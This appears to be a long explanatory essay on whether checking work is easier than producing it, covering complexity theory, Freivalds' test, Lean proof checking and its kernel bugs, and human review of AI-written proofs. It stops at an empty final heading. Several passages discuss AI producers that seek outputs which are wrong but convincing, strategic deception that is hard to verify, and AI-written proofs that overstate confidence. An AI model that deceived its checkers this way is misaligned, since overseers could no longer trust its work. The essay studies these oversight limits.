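# Is checking easier than producing, and when can a weaker critic catch a stronger producer's errors?

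## What does it mean for checking to be easier than producing?

Many kinds of work take far less effort to check than to produce. A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone who can read digits can confirm the finished grid in a minute or two. Computer scientists have a precise theory of this gap. Journals, auditors and safety inspectorates depend on it when they employ a few people to check the work of many. Researchers who study how to supervise artificial intelligence (AI) also depend on it, because several of their plans have people or small AI models judge systems more capable than themselves.

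The producer makes an output, and the checker accepts or rejects it. The checker's miss rate is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it rejects. Neither rate has much to do with how much effort the check takes. For example, a referee who approves every manuscript without reading it does very little work and has a miss rate of 100 per cent. "Checking is easier than producing" can therefore mean only that checking takes less effort than producing, or it can mean that such a low-effort check also catches nearly all errors, and evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second.

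In reinforcement learning from human feedback, companies that build conversational models such as ChatGPT pay people to rate the models' answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the conversational model until its answers earn high predicted ratings. If raters accept a wrong answer, training makes more answers like it. Jan Leike, who co-led the alignment team at OpenAI until 2024, expected the method to start failing once tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably. Leike (2023) argued in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that the limit on what people can evaluate does not rise as the models improve.

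### Certificates and the class NP

In the theory of computation, the class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in a number of steps no larger than some fixed power of the question's size. The class NP contains those whose yes-answers have short certificates, which are extra evidence that makes the answer quick to check. An example is whether a lorry can visit 200 given towns and return home in under 5,000 kilometres. If it can, the route is the certificate, and the checker adds up 200 distances. Nobody knows a method that always finds such a route quickly.

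Every question in P is also in NP, since a checker who can quickly work out the answer needs no certificate. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that NP also contains questions outside P, and that checking an answer to those questions is therefore easier than finding one.

The definition guarantees certificates only for yes-answers. The claim that no route under 5,000 kilometres exists covers every possible route, and nobody knows a kind of short evidence that would prove it for every map. The same asymmetry appears in software. A single input on which a program fails proves that it has a bug, and the checker can confirm this by running the program, but proving that it has no bugs requires ruling out failure on every input. A blog post, *LLM verification* (2025), lists whether code fulfils its specification (the exact statement of what a correct output must satisfy)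 among the things that are hard to verify, and contrasts this with whether code passes one specific test. It also lists whether a human-written proof is sound as hard to verify. Confirming a flaw that someone has pointed out is a different task from establishing that no flaw exists, and people who disagree about checking often have different tasks in mind.

### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

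Some claims about every part of an output can still be checked reliably with little effort. One example, small enough to work through in full, is a test that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s.

A matrix is a table of numbers. If *A* and *B* are matrices with *n* rows and *n* columns, the schoolbook method finds each entry of their product *AB* by multiplying a row of *A* by a column of *B*, number by number, and adding the results. This takes *n* multiplications for each of *n*² entries, or *n*³ in all, which is a billion when *n* = 1,000. Faster methods exist, but according to Raskhodnikova's *Randomness in Computing* (2022), the fastest known way to check a product without using randomness is to do the multiplication again.

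Freivalds' check uses chance to test a producer's claim that *AB* = *C*, where all three are *n* × *n* tables. The checker tosses a coin *n* times to make a column *r* of zeros and ones, then computes *A*(*Br*) and *Cr*. It accepts if the two are equal and rejects otherwise. Because the checker computes *Br* first, it never needs the product *AB*. It only multiplies a table by a column three times, using *n*² multiplications each time, so a round takes three million multiplications for *n* = 1,000.

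Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the producer writes 51 instead of 50. If the coins give *r* = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43) and the checker misses the error. If they give (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), so the checker rejects. Two of the four possible columns, (0, 1) and (1, 1), reveal the error, so the checker has a one-half chance of missing it in one round.

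Any wrong table *C* passes one round with probability at most 1/2. The University of Washington lecture notes *randomized algorithms* prove this in a few lines, starting from the table of errors *D* = *AB* − *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has at least one nonzero entry *d*, in row *i* and column *j*. The wrong table passes only if every entry of *Dr* is zero, including entry *i*. Suppose the checker tosses the coin for position *j* last. The other terms in entry *i* have then added up to some fixed number *s*, and the last coin makes the entry either *s* or *s* + *d*. At most one of these two different numbers is zero, and the coin picks it with probability 1/2.

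Each further round, with a fresh column, halves the bound again. Twenty rounds take about 60 million multiplications, roughly a seventeenth of the billion that the schoolbook method needs, and a wrong table passes all twenty with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. A correct table always passes. For comparison, *INF 554 Lecture 1* (2014) cites an IBM study which found that cosmic rays cause about one memory error per 256 megabytes per month, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ per byte per second. Fifty rounds bring the test's error bound below that figure.

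Spot checks using the same 60 million multiplications would recompute only 60,000 of the million entries, and would miss a single wrong entry with probability 94 per cent. The random column does better because each round includes about half of all the entries of *C* in the comparison.

The proof does not depend on who made *C* or why, so the bound is the same for a careless student as for an adversary who knows the test and has unlimited computing power. A check is called sound if it never accepts wrong outputs, or does so only with a known small probability, whoever produced them. Here, soundness requires the producer to commit to *C* before learning the random columns. In the small example, a producer who knew that the checker would use (1, 0) could write anything in the second column of *C* without being caught. Using twenty columns would not help if the producer knew them in advance,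 because a table with a thousand columns leaves room for errors that cancel against all twenty.

### Tasks where producing is easier

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), used computer programs to argue against the claim that checking is easier than producing. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it finishes instead of running forever, because it can just print a word and stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Running a program settles the question only if it halts, since one that has been running for a year may still halt later. Wentworth concluded that checking is easier than producing among problems in NP, which amounts to saying that it is easier for problems whose solutions are already easy to check.

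The example is somewhat misleading because the producer needs only one program of its own choosing, while the checker must handle any program. In practice, too, the checker rarely gets to choose what it checks. If both face the same question, however, checking never has to be harder than producing, because the checker can ignore what it receives and solve the question from scratch. That guarantee is of little use to a checker who lacks the producer's ability.

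Prime numbers show the same reversal in a more familiar setting. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives an example of the usual direction, where checking is easier. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second. The direction reverses when the producer multiplies two such primes, hands over only the product, and claims that it has exactly two prime factors. This takes the producer almost no time, but the checker has no practical way to confirm the claim. If the producer also sends the two primes, the checker can confirm it quickly by multiplying them, comparing the result with the number, and running a standard fast test to see that each factor is prime. False factors would not help a dishonest producer, because they would fail one of these steps.

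The same claim can be hopeless or trivial to check, depending on what comes with it. A checker can therefore refuse any claim that arrives without a certificate. Someone collecting halting programs could accept only those that have no loops or other repetition, or that come with a proof that they halt, which a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs step by step) could then check. This rule raises the false alarm rate, because it also rejects programs that do halt but whose programmers cannot show it.

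### Wentworth and Christiano

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, answered Wentworth that most people's confidence in checking comes from daily life and has little to do with complexity theory. Reviewing a paper takes less work than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with far less effort than it took to commit, and a buyer can recognise useful software without being able to write it. He thinks the halting example depends on borderline cases. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and receives one of 6.0000001 inches needs very fine instruments to judge it, but can also just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who wants a halting program can send back any program that does not obviously halt.

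Wentworth replied that a producer who wants to deceive will look for an output that is wrong but seems clear to the checker, who then won't send it back. He also argued that reviewing is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to find every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he said, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that under the same threat nobody would write papers either, and that delegating to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

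Suppose a reviewer finds each error in a paper with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If the paper has ten errors, the reviewer will almost certainly find at least one, but will find all ten only about 35 times in 100. Such a review strongly deters a producer who loses everything if a single error comes to light, but it gives little assurance to a reader who needs the paper to be free of error.

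They argued most about secure software. Christiano granted that verifying the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide one flaw anywhere and the defender has to search everywhere. He proposed applying the asymmetry between producing and checking a second time, by having an AI system look for the flaw so that a person only has to confirm what it reports. He asked for an example of a vulnerability that is still hard to confirm after someone has pointed it out. He said the entries he had seen from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour were fairly easy for lay people to recognise once someone had explained the trick.

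Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, because people would not recognise an example that was too hard to confirm. He cited juries, whose verdicts he called notoriously unreliable even though they hear each lawyer attack the other's case. Another participant objected that juries may err for other reasons. Christiano answered that difficulty comes in degrees, so one can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. In software, a working attack proves that a flaw exists even if nobody can follow the reasoning behind the attack.

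Christiano has the stronger argument about reported flaws, but unreported flaws remain a problem. Another participant observed that repeatedly finding and fixing bugs never by itself gives grounds for believing that the code does exactly what its owner wants. To conclude that code has no bugs because the assistant found none, the checker needs to know the assistant's miss rate. Freivalds' test has a proven bound on that rate, but an AI assistant that searches code for bugs does not, so someone has to measure it.

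Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, later extended the argument to goods in general. Most objects in his house, he wrote, would turn out on close study to have avoidable flaws he had never thought to look for, and manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers do not notice. He also could not write a specification for the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values, and a purported proof that one model is the best would not help, because he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were right. Code from a contractor raises the same problem, because stating formally what the code should do can take at least as much work as writing it.

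Other researchers objected that Wentworth had changed the claim. Judging a refrigerator badly is still far easier than building a better one, so checking can be easier than producing and still be hard to do well. The objection is correct, but it also means that knowing checking is easier is little help to anyone who has to rely on the check. In the discussion, Wentworth narrowed his claim to AI systems with at least one property that is both necessary for safety and hard to verify, such as the absence of strategic deception. He argued that one such property is enough to block the plan of handing alignment work to AI. He described his account of Christiano's opinion as a best guess, and some participants rejected it as inaccurate.

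### From puzzles to research

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) treats the gap between checking and producing as a matter of degree. Sudoku and crosswords are much easier to check than to solve, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some things are harder to check than to produce. An essay's factual claims may take longer to verify than the essay took to write, and anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits a population would take years. Wei's claim that a lay person can quickly tell whether a website like Instagram is working is less convincing, because a lay person can quickly see whether the pages load but not whether the site leaks its users' data.

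Wei also observes that people can widen the gap by preparing in advance. With an answer key, marking a competition problem is trivial, and with a good set of tests, a programmer can check a solution without reading the code. These aids mostly shift the work of checking to an earlier stage, since somebody has to solve the problem or think of the right tests first. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five helpful properties: agreement on what a good solution is, checks that take seconds, the ability to run many checks at once, low noise (verdicts that track a solution's real quality), and scores that rank solutions by quality. Only low noise bears directly on the miss rate. If the law is right, models will improve fastest on tasks that are already easy to check, and supervisors will need help most on the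 rest.

Research is one of those tasks, and Leike has made the boldest claim about it. In a December 2022 post, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*, he wrote that evaluation is easier than generation and that this is "true for alignment research as well". His strategy depends on this claim, because it has AI systems do alignment research and people judge the results. In the 2023 talk, he supported the general principle by pointing out that spectators can see who is winning a game without being able to play it, and that buyers can choose between smartphones without being able to build one. He allowed exceptions from cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. For code, he relied on the same two-stage arrangement as Christiano, in which a model points out a possible bug and a person confirms it. He conceded that the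 model might not find every bug and that it is hard to know when to trust it.

Wrong judgements about sport or a phone purchase tend to come to light, because a game has a score and the buyer has to live with the phone. This happens much less in alignment research. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) repeated that evaluation is easier than generation "in particular for alignment research", but he also said that it is really difficult to say what good or correct alignment research is, since researchers often have no true labels to compare their judgements with. Without such labels, nobody can calculate how often evaluators miss errors, so evaluating this research may take less effort than doing it, but the reliability of the evaluation is still unknown. He thought at the time that paid raters could usually still tell whether a conversational model's answer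 was good. He has since qualified that view, and is quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* as saying that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode" because its models are not yet really superhuman.

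## Is a formal proof easier to check than to find?

People who evaluate alignment research have no answer key to count their misses against, but mathematicians can write a proof so explicitly that a small computer program can check every step. They do this with a proof assistant. AI companies mostly use one called Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started in 2013 while working at Microsoft. The Lean Focused Research Organisation, a non-profit he co-founded in 2023, now develops it.

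### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof in Lean consists of a statement and a proof object, which spells out how the statement follows from definitions, earlier theorems and axioms (assumptions that mathematicians accept without proof).

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement that, for any propositions *p* and *q*, if "*p* and *q*" holds, then "*q* and *p*" holds too. The letter *h* stands for the assumption "*p* and *q*". The second line is the proof object. The second half of the assumption, `h.right`, proves *q*, and the first half, `h.left`, proves *p*. The rule `And.intro` combines proofs of two propositions into a proof of the two joined by "and".

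Lean's kernel is the part that accepts or rejects proof objects. Here it looks up *h* and determines that `h.right` proves *q* and `h.left` proves *p*. It applies the rule to these two proofs to obtain a proof of "*q* and *p*", compares this with the statement and accepts. If the author had put `h.left` before `h.right`, the kernel would have obtained "*p* and *q*" and rejected the proof.

Checking a formal proof takes no mathematical talent because the kernel never has to find the next step. The proof object, which serves as the certificate, specifies every rule and what to apply it to. The proof of a famous theorem has far more steps than a simple proof, but the kernel checks each one in the same way.

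People seldom write proof objects by hand. To prove that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* for whole numbers, a user can type `by grind`, which starts a search program that comes with Lean. Slides from Lean describe the output of `grind` as ordinary proof objects that the kernel can check. A mistake in `grind` can therefore waste a user's time, but it cannot make the kernel accept a false theorem. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) mention a mistake that led `grind` to build a faulty proof, which the kernel rejected. The same protection applies when the proof comes from a student or a language model.

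Checking is also fast. Lean's shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, contains more than 270,000 theorems contributed by over 750 people. Lean Kernel Arena's test results page, *Checker "kiota"*, reports that one independently written kernel rechecked the whole library in 36.8 minutes, which is more than a hundred theorems a second.

Checking can succeed even when the checkers don't fully understand the proof. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged others to formalise one of his own theorems because he still had "some small lingering doubts" about the proof. Johan Commelin led a team that verified it with only minor corrections and, according to the slides from Lean, without fully understanding it. But the team also had to write the formal proof, and that work used to make the method too expensive for most purposes. In Superinteressante's interview *Um brasileiro nos bastidores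 de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura recalled that proving a piece of software correct once cost ten times as much as building it.

AI models have sharply reduced the time it takes to formalise a proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had planned to spend five years formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and de Moura said in the same interview that AI did it in 11 days. Anthropic announced the result, which is 13 million lines of Lean according to Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines, found with the company's model Claude. Lean's developers ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in it a day later, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check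 new results*. No person could read a proof of that length, so only the kernel can check it.

The kernel also rejects some correct proofs. Its equality test sometimes fails on two expressions that are equal, and the author then has to spell out more of the argument. A short proof can also require an enormous calculation, so since August 2026 the kernel has by default rejected any number that takes up more than 128 megabytes. Lean's designers can tolerate these false alarms because an author can repair a rejected proof. Accepting an invalid proof is far worse, because once a kernel accepts a single contradiction, the ordinary rules of logic let anyone prove any statement, true or false.

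### Bugs in the kernel

A bug elsewhere in Lean usually leads at worst to a proof that the kernel rejects, but a bug in the kernel can let a false theorem through. Designers therefore keep the kernel small enough for a few people to read closely and for others to rewrite from scratch. The official kernel is written in C++. Chris Bailey wrote an independent one, nanoda, in Rust, and Mario Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean itself. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. Both will accept a false proof only if each has a flaw that lets it through.

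In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Nobody has proved or refuted it in nearly a century. Ramana Kumar produced the invalid disproof with AI assistance and published it on 25 July. A week-old copy of nanoda also accepted it.

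On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short derivation of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour later and released a corrected version the same day. Their postmortem, quoted at length in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the failure to two unrelated bugs, one in Lean's kernel and one in the old nanoda, both of which Kumar's proof exploited. When a user defines a new type of mathematical object, Lean's kernel generates some auxiliary definitions. In one unusual case, these definitions omitted part of what the user had supplied, so the kernel never checked it. The old nanoda did check that part, but it failed to verify a name in another kind of expression.

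Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and its maintainer fixed it, a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Nanoda protected only users who had updated it. Lean4lean would not have helped the others, because Carneiro had copied the part of the official kernel that contained the gap. Rewriting a checker in another language gives little independence if the author copies its reasoning.

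The Collatz bug was one of several that summer. Six days before fixing it, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The release notes for version 4.33.0, dated 10 August, list five soundness bugs, including these two, and a possible sixth. Proofs that exploited two of the five could pass comparator, the tool the developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest, unless the user also ran an external kernel such as nanoda. Later that month Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, which he found with the company's internal models. Lean (2026) fixed them in version 4.33.1 on 21 August.

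In September, the security company Trail of Bits published a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, short enough to fit in a screenshot, that exploited a bug outside Lean's kernel. Lean lets a proof run part of a calculation in compiled code, which is faster but means that anyone who accepts the proof must also trust the compiler. For one function that cuts up text, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different answers to an extreme input, which was enough to derive a contradiction. Lean's developers fixed the dangerous part of the bug about three hours after the report and the rest within five days.

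| Bug | What went wrong, in general terms | What other checks showed |
|---|---|---|
| First of Selsam's three | The kernel's verdict on whether two expressions were equal could depend on what it had compared before | nanoda rejected both false proofs built on it |
| Second of Selsam's three | The kernel let through an expression that it could not classify | nanoda accepted the false proof too; Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the bug |
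| Third of Selsam's three | A counter in the computer's memory overflowed | Kernels that do not run on Lean's own runtime system were unaffected |
| Trail of Bits' | Compiled code disagreed with the logical definition | The list of axioms behind the theorem, which Lean prints on request, includes an extra one for the compiler |

Three of these four would not have fooled a user who ran nanoda or read the list of axioms, which supports the case for independent kernels. But in the fourth, a separately written kernel made the same mistake, so independent kernels don't catch every error. The memory bug also shows that a user has to trust the software the kernel runs on, as well as the few thousand lines of the kernel itself. Until August, the official Linux releases also included an old version of an arithmetic library with errors that could, in rare cases, make Lean's results wrong.

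Other proof assistants have had the same trouble. An AI model helped find seven bugs in Rocq, an older system. Machine Logic's post about the Collatz affair, *Why is it all in the kernel?*, points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many others.

How much these bugs matter depends on who writes the proofs. Lean (2026) reported in September that all three of Selsam's bugs need a deliberately constructed input and do not affect people who only check their own ordinary code. Writing proofs in the normal way could not trigger the Collatz bug either. A mathematician who makes an honest mistake is therefore very unlikely to make one that the kernel misses. A producer who searches for holes is more likely to get a false proof accepted, and capable AI models have made that search much easier. Freivalds' test has a proven bound on the chance of missing an error, and the bound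 holds against any adversary. The mathematical theory behind Lean may be sound against any adversary too, but the program that people run has no such bound.

Testing and proof can narrow the difference. Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress* compares many kernels on 97 proofs they should reject and 150 they should accept, and its organisers especially ask for more proofs that should be rejected. The tests can only cover errors that somebody has already thought of. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* uses Lean to prove that a Lean kernel follows its rules, and this work has exposed one soundness bug.

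### Errors in the statement

Even a perfect kernel can check only whether the proof proves the statement in the file, not whether that statement is the one the mathematician intended.

Suppose someone writes Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and every *n* greater than 2, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* is not equal to *cⁿ*". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 1³ = 1³, so the statement is false. Someone will probably notice the counterexample when attempts at a proof fail. But if the statement instead requires *n* to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number meets the condition, so the statement is vacuously true. Lean's kernel will then accept a one-line proof under the name Fermat's Last Theorem.

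*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how often careful people make such errors. The team spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 papers in Lean by hand, without the proofs. The papers had appeared since 2020 in the *Annals*, a leading journal of pure mathematics. The team, which included mathematicians from several fields who had worked with Lean before, reviewed every statement in depth for wrong edge cases, missing assumptions and departures from the paper.

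They then had AI models audit each file three times, using Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude Fable 5 again. The instructions suggested testing the definitions on special cases and trying to prove or disprove special cases of the theorem. The audits found nothing mathematically significant for 32 papers. For 11, they found mistakes in the formal statement that the human review had missed. For the remaining 7, the theorem was false as published because the paper had left out a necessary assumption.

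Most of the omissions were trivial. One theorem about polynomials holds only when *n* is at least 3, and another needs a certain set to be non-empty. Specialists assume such conditions without noticing, but a formal statement has to include them. Human reviewers had caught slips in two further papers, including a definition that said "least" instead of "greatest". In all, nine of the papers had slips, and the human reviewers found those in only two.

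The 11 faulty files are 22 per cent of the set, a poor result for reviewers who knew exactly what to look for. The human review's miss rate is unknown, because nobody counted the errors the reviewers caught. The result is worse given that Browning and colleagues started with the statements that were easiest to formalise. In 36 of the 50 cases, Mathlib already had every definition they needed.

Nobody has found another error in the files since their release. By 2 October, outside groups had also submitted formal proofs of 40 of the 50 statements, and the kernel had accepted them. An accepted proof is good evidence that a statement is true, unlike the first version of Fermat's theorem above. It is no evidence that the statement is as strong as the one in the paper, so the proofs cannot reveal an error of the second kind.

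FormalConjectures is a larger collection that focuses on open problems but also includes solved ones. By the same date it had 3,604 formal statements, and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections to statements that did not have the intended meaning. That is about one correction for every seven statements, although several corrections may concern the same statement, and other errors may remain undiscovered. Errors can last longer in the open problems, because a false version of an unsolved problem is difficult to tell apart from a hard one.

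A release by OpenAI shows how much reading a checker can skip when a proof is formal, and what the checker must still read. On 1 August 2026 the company published ten results on long-standing open problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its model Astra found the arguments with about $2,000 worth of computation. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, and the model formalised each argument in Lean.

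The manuscripts fill 249 pages, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that a reader checking the formal version needs to read only twelve statements. A file in the release lists them by name, with the axioms behind each. The main files leave no steps unproved, add no axioms to Lean's three standard ones, and do not rely on the compiler. Anyone can confirm this by running Lean.

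One of the ten results, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, shows what reading a formal statement involves. The conjecture concerns convex shapes in *n* dimensions whose interior contains exactly one point with whole-number coordinates, located at the shape's centre of mass. The largest possible volume is (*n* + 1)*ⁿ*/*n*!, which in the plane is 9/2. The triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2) reaches this bound. Its centre of mass, (0, 0), is the only whole-number point in its interior, though several others lie on its edges. If the formal statement also ruled out other whole-number points on the edges, it would exclude this triangle. The kernel would still accept a proof of this narrower statement, which would be true but would not be Ehrhart's conjecture.

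A reader therefore has to trace every definition in the twelve statements back to terms already settled in the library. This is still far less work than studying 249 pages, but it requires someone who knows the subject well enough to notice when a definition is slightly off. In this release, the model that found the arguments also wrote the formal versions, and noze reports that the file lists their review status as "agent-reviewed". The model could have carried a misunderstanding of the problem from the argument into the formal statement without any mathematician outside OpenAI comparing the two.

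The same issue arises with another OpenAI proof, which the company announced in September as a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. De Moura told Superinteressante that members of the Lean community had run the proof's hundreds of thousands of lines through checkers they had built themselves, and that it passed. Mathematicians were still arguing about whether the proof answers the original question, and a kernel can't settle that.

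For much of current mathematics, nobody can yet write down the formal statement. The *Annals* published 207 papers in the period that Browning and colleagues covered, and 157 of them have yet to be stated in Lean. For 30 of these, the team judged that formalising the necessary definitions would be a major research project. Until someone does that work, checking those theorems depends on people who read the proofs in prose.

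## Can readers reliably check a proof written in ordinary prose?

Mathematicians write most proofs for specialists who can fill in omitted details. Following such a proof is usually much easier than finding it, but it takes some of the same skill, and a reader can accept a wrong step.

### What a referee does

A journal editor sends a submitted paper to one or more specialists, usually anonymous and unpaid, who judge whether the result is important enough for the journal and whether the proof is right. These referees can often judge importance in an afternoon, but checking the proof can take months. They decide which steps to work through and which to accept because they look routine.

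A prose proof uses phrases like "clearly" or "by a standard argument" in place of steps that a Lean proof object would spell out. This saves the author a few lines but leaves each reader to fill in the missing steps. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong. A lemma states that *x*² ≥ *x* for every real number *x*, because *x* and *x* − 1 always have the same sign. If they did, their product *x*² − *x* could never be negative, and the lemma would follow. A reader who tries 2 and −3 finds nothing wrong. But *x* and *x* − 1 have opposite signs when *x* is between 0 and 1, so the lemma fails there. For example, when *x* = 1/2, *x*² is only 1/4.

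KAPPA is software in which AI agents translate a paper's proofs into Lean, following the paper's own steps. When She and Wang ran it on the uncorrected versions of three published statistics papers, it found the known error in each, along with further problems that they confirmed by hand. One paper, on a sampling method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, calls a corollary "a direct consequence" of a theorem, but the theorem assumes that a certain gradient does not grow too fast, which is false for some of the cases the corollary covers. The correction appeared seven years after the paper.

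When a proof contains an error, the theorem is often still true. Of three recent corrections that She and Wang cite, two repair the proof of a true theorem and only one changes a false statement. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) formalised a published proof that supports a landmark result in quantum complexity theory. They had to correct some of its conditions and intermediate error bounds, but the main theorem still held in a slightly stronger form. Mathematicians can tolerate many missed errors of this kind, as long as somebody understands the argument well enough to repair it.

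### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of balls of equal size fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent. In August 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof, part of which he had worked on with his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data, because it required far too many calculations to do by hand.

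The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a panel of twelve referees led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. In 2003, after about four years, the panel reported that it was 99 per cent certain the proof was correct. But it could not certify the proof and did not expect to later, because the referees had run out of energy. They had confirmed many individual claims but could not check all the computer calculations. The 99 per cent figure expressed how confident they felt, as they had no record of how often panels like theirs are wrong. The *Annals* published a shortened version in 2005, and the full proof appeared in another journal in 2006.

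Hales wanted more than that, and in January 2003 he started Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof, which he expected to take about 20 person-years. In 2010, he and several colleagues published a list of errata for the original proof. The team finished the formal proof on 10 August 2014, after more than eleven years, using the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. Hales and 21 co-authors published an account in 2017. The formal proof follows a reorganised version of the argument, so it confirms the referees' opinion of the theorem but doesn't certify every line they read.

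### The unit-distance counterexample

Readers had far less trouble with a much shorter proof. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He found that a suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The model replaced the grid with points from more elaborate number systems, and obtained at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many *n*, where δ is a fixed positive number.

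Two researchers at OpenAI asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check the proof because he knew the algebraic number theory it used. In Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Litt recalls that it did not take him long to convince himself that the proof was correct. He and eight other mathematicians wrote this companion paper, which OpenAI had asked for, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. The paper gives a simpler and somewhat more general version of the model's proof. Rewriting an argument is a stricter test than reading it, because the writer has to supply a reason for each step and will usually notice when there isn't one.

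The conditions for checking this proof were unusually good. The problem was famous, so leading experts were willing to spend time on it, and OpenAI could pick people with the right background. Expertise in a neighbouring field would not have been enough. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who works in combinatorics, wrote that he did not know enough algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. Victor Wang, another of the nine, pointed out that the argument fits in a few pages for someone with a graduate course or two in the subject. He thought people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer.

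Those few pages rest on a large body of earlier work that the readers took on trust. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version of the model's manuscript that assumes two results from the literature. Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that by 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI had used the company's model Sol to produce a formal proof that assumes nothing beyond the axioms. That proof, for which Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean, confirmed the experts' judgment of the original.

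Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, warned against generalising from this success, because the public does not see all the times an AI model has wrongly claimed a proof. She expects that it will often be easier for models to convince people they have a proof than to produce a correct one.

### First Proof

A group of mathematicians set up First Proof to test AI models on research problems whose solutions the group had found but not published. In February 2026 they released ten problems and gave people about a week to solve them. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, language models produced a confident proof for every problem in the team's own tests, but only two proofs were correct. A reader who judged by tone would have accepted the other eight.

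OpenAI also submitted ten attempts, written by its newest internal models with some feedback from human experts. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had a high chance of being correct. Outside mathematicians almost immediately pointed out possible gaps in at least one of them. In *First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI kept five of the six on its list but said it now believed its attempt at problem 2, which it had at first thought likely correct, was wrong. Its first round of checking had therefore accepted at least one wrong proof out of six. Calculating the miss rate of that round would require a settled verdict on all ten attempts.

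Even the organisers had no exact count of how many of the ten first-round problems AI had solved, as they had not formally graded the attempts. Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that one organiser, Lauren Williams of Harvard, estimated the number at around six to eight.

For the second round, the organisers ran ten new problems through four AI systems themselves and paid 30 mathematicians to grade the answers. The graders met at Harvard in June and found at least one correct solution to seven of the problems. Some solutions were flawless, some needed minor revisions, and others failed. Williams told Scientific American that grading an AI-written solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task". Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told Johnson it takes a lot of effort to convince yourself that such a proof is right, because the AI "somehow doesn't write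 in an honest way". Readers normally rely on an author to slow down where the argument is delicate. If every step is written with the same confidence, they have to find the delicate places themselves.

### A false alarm about OpenAI's ten manuscripts

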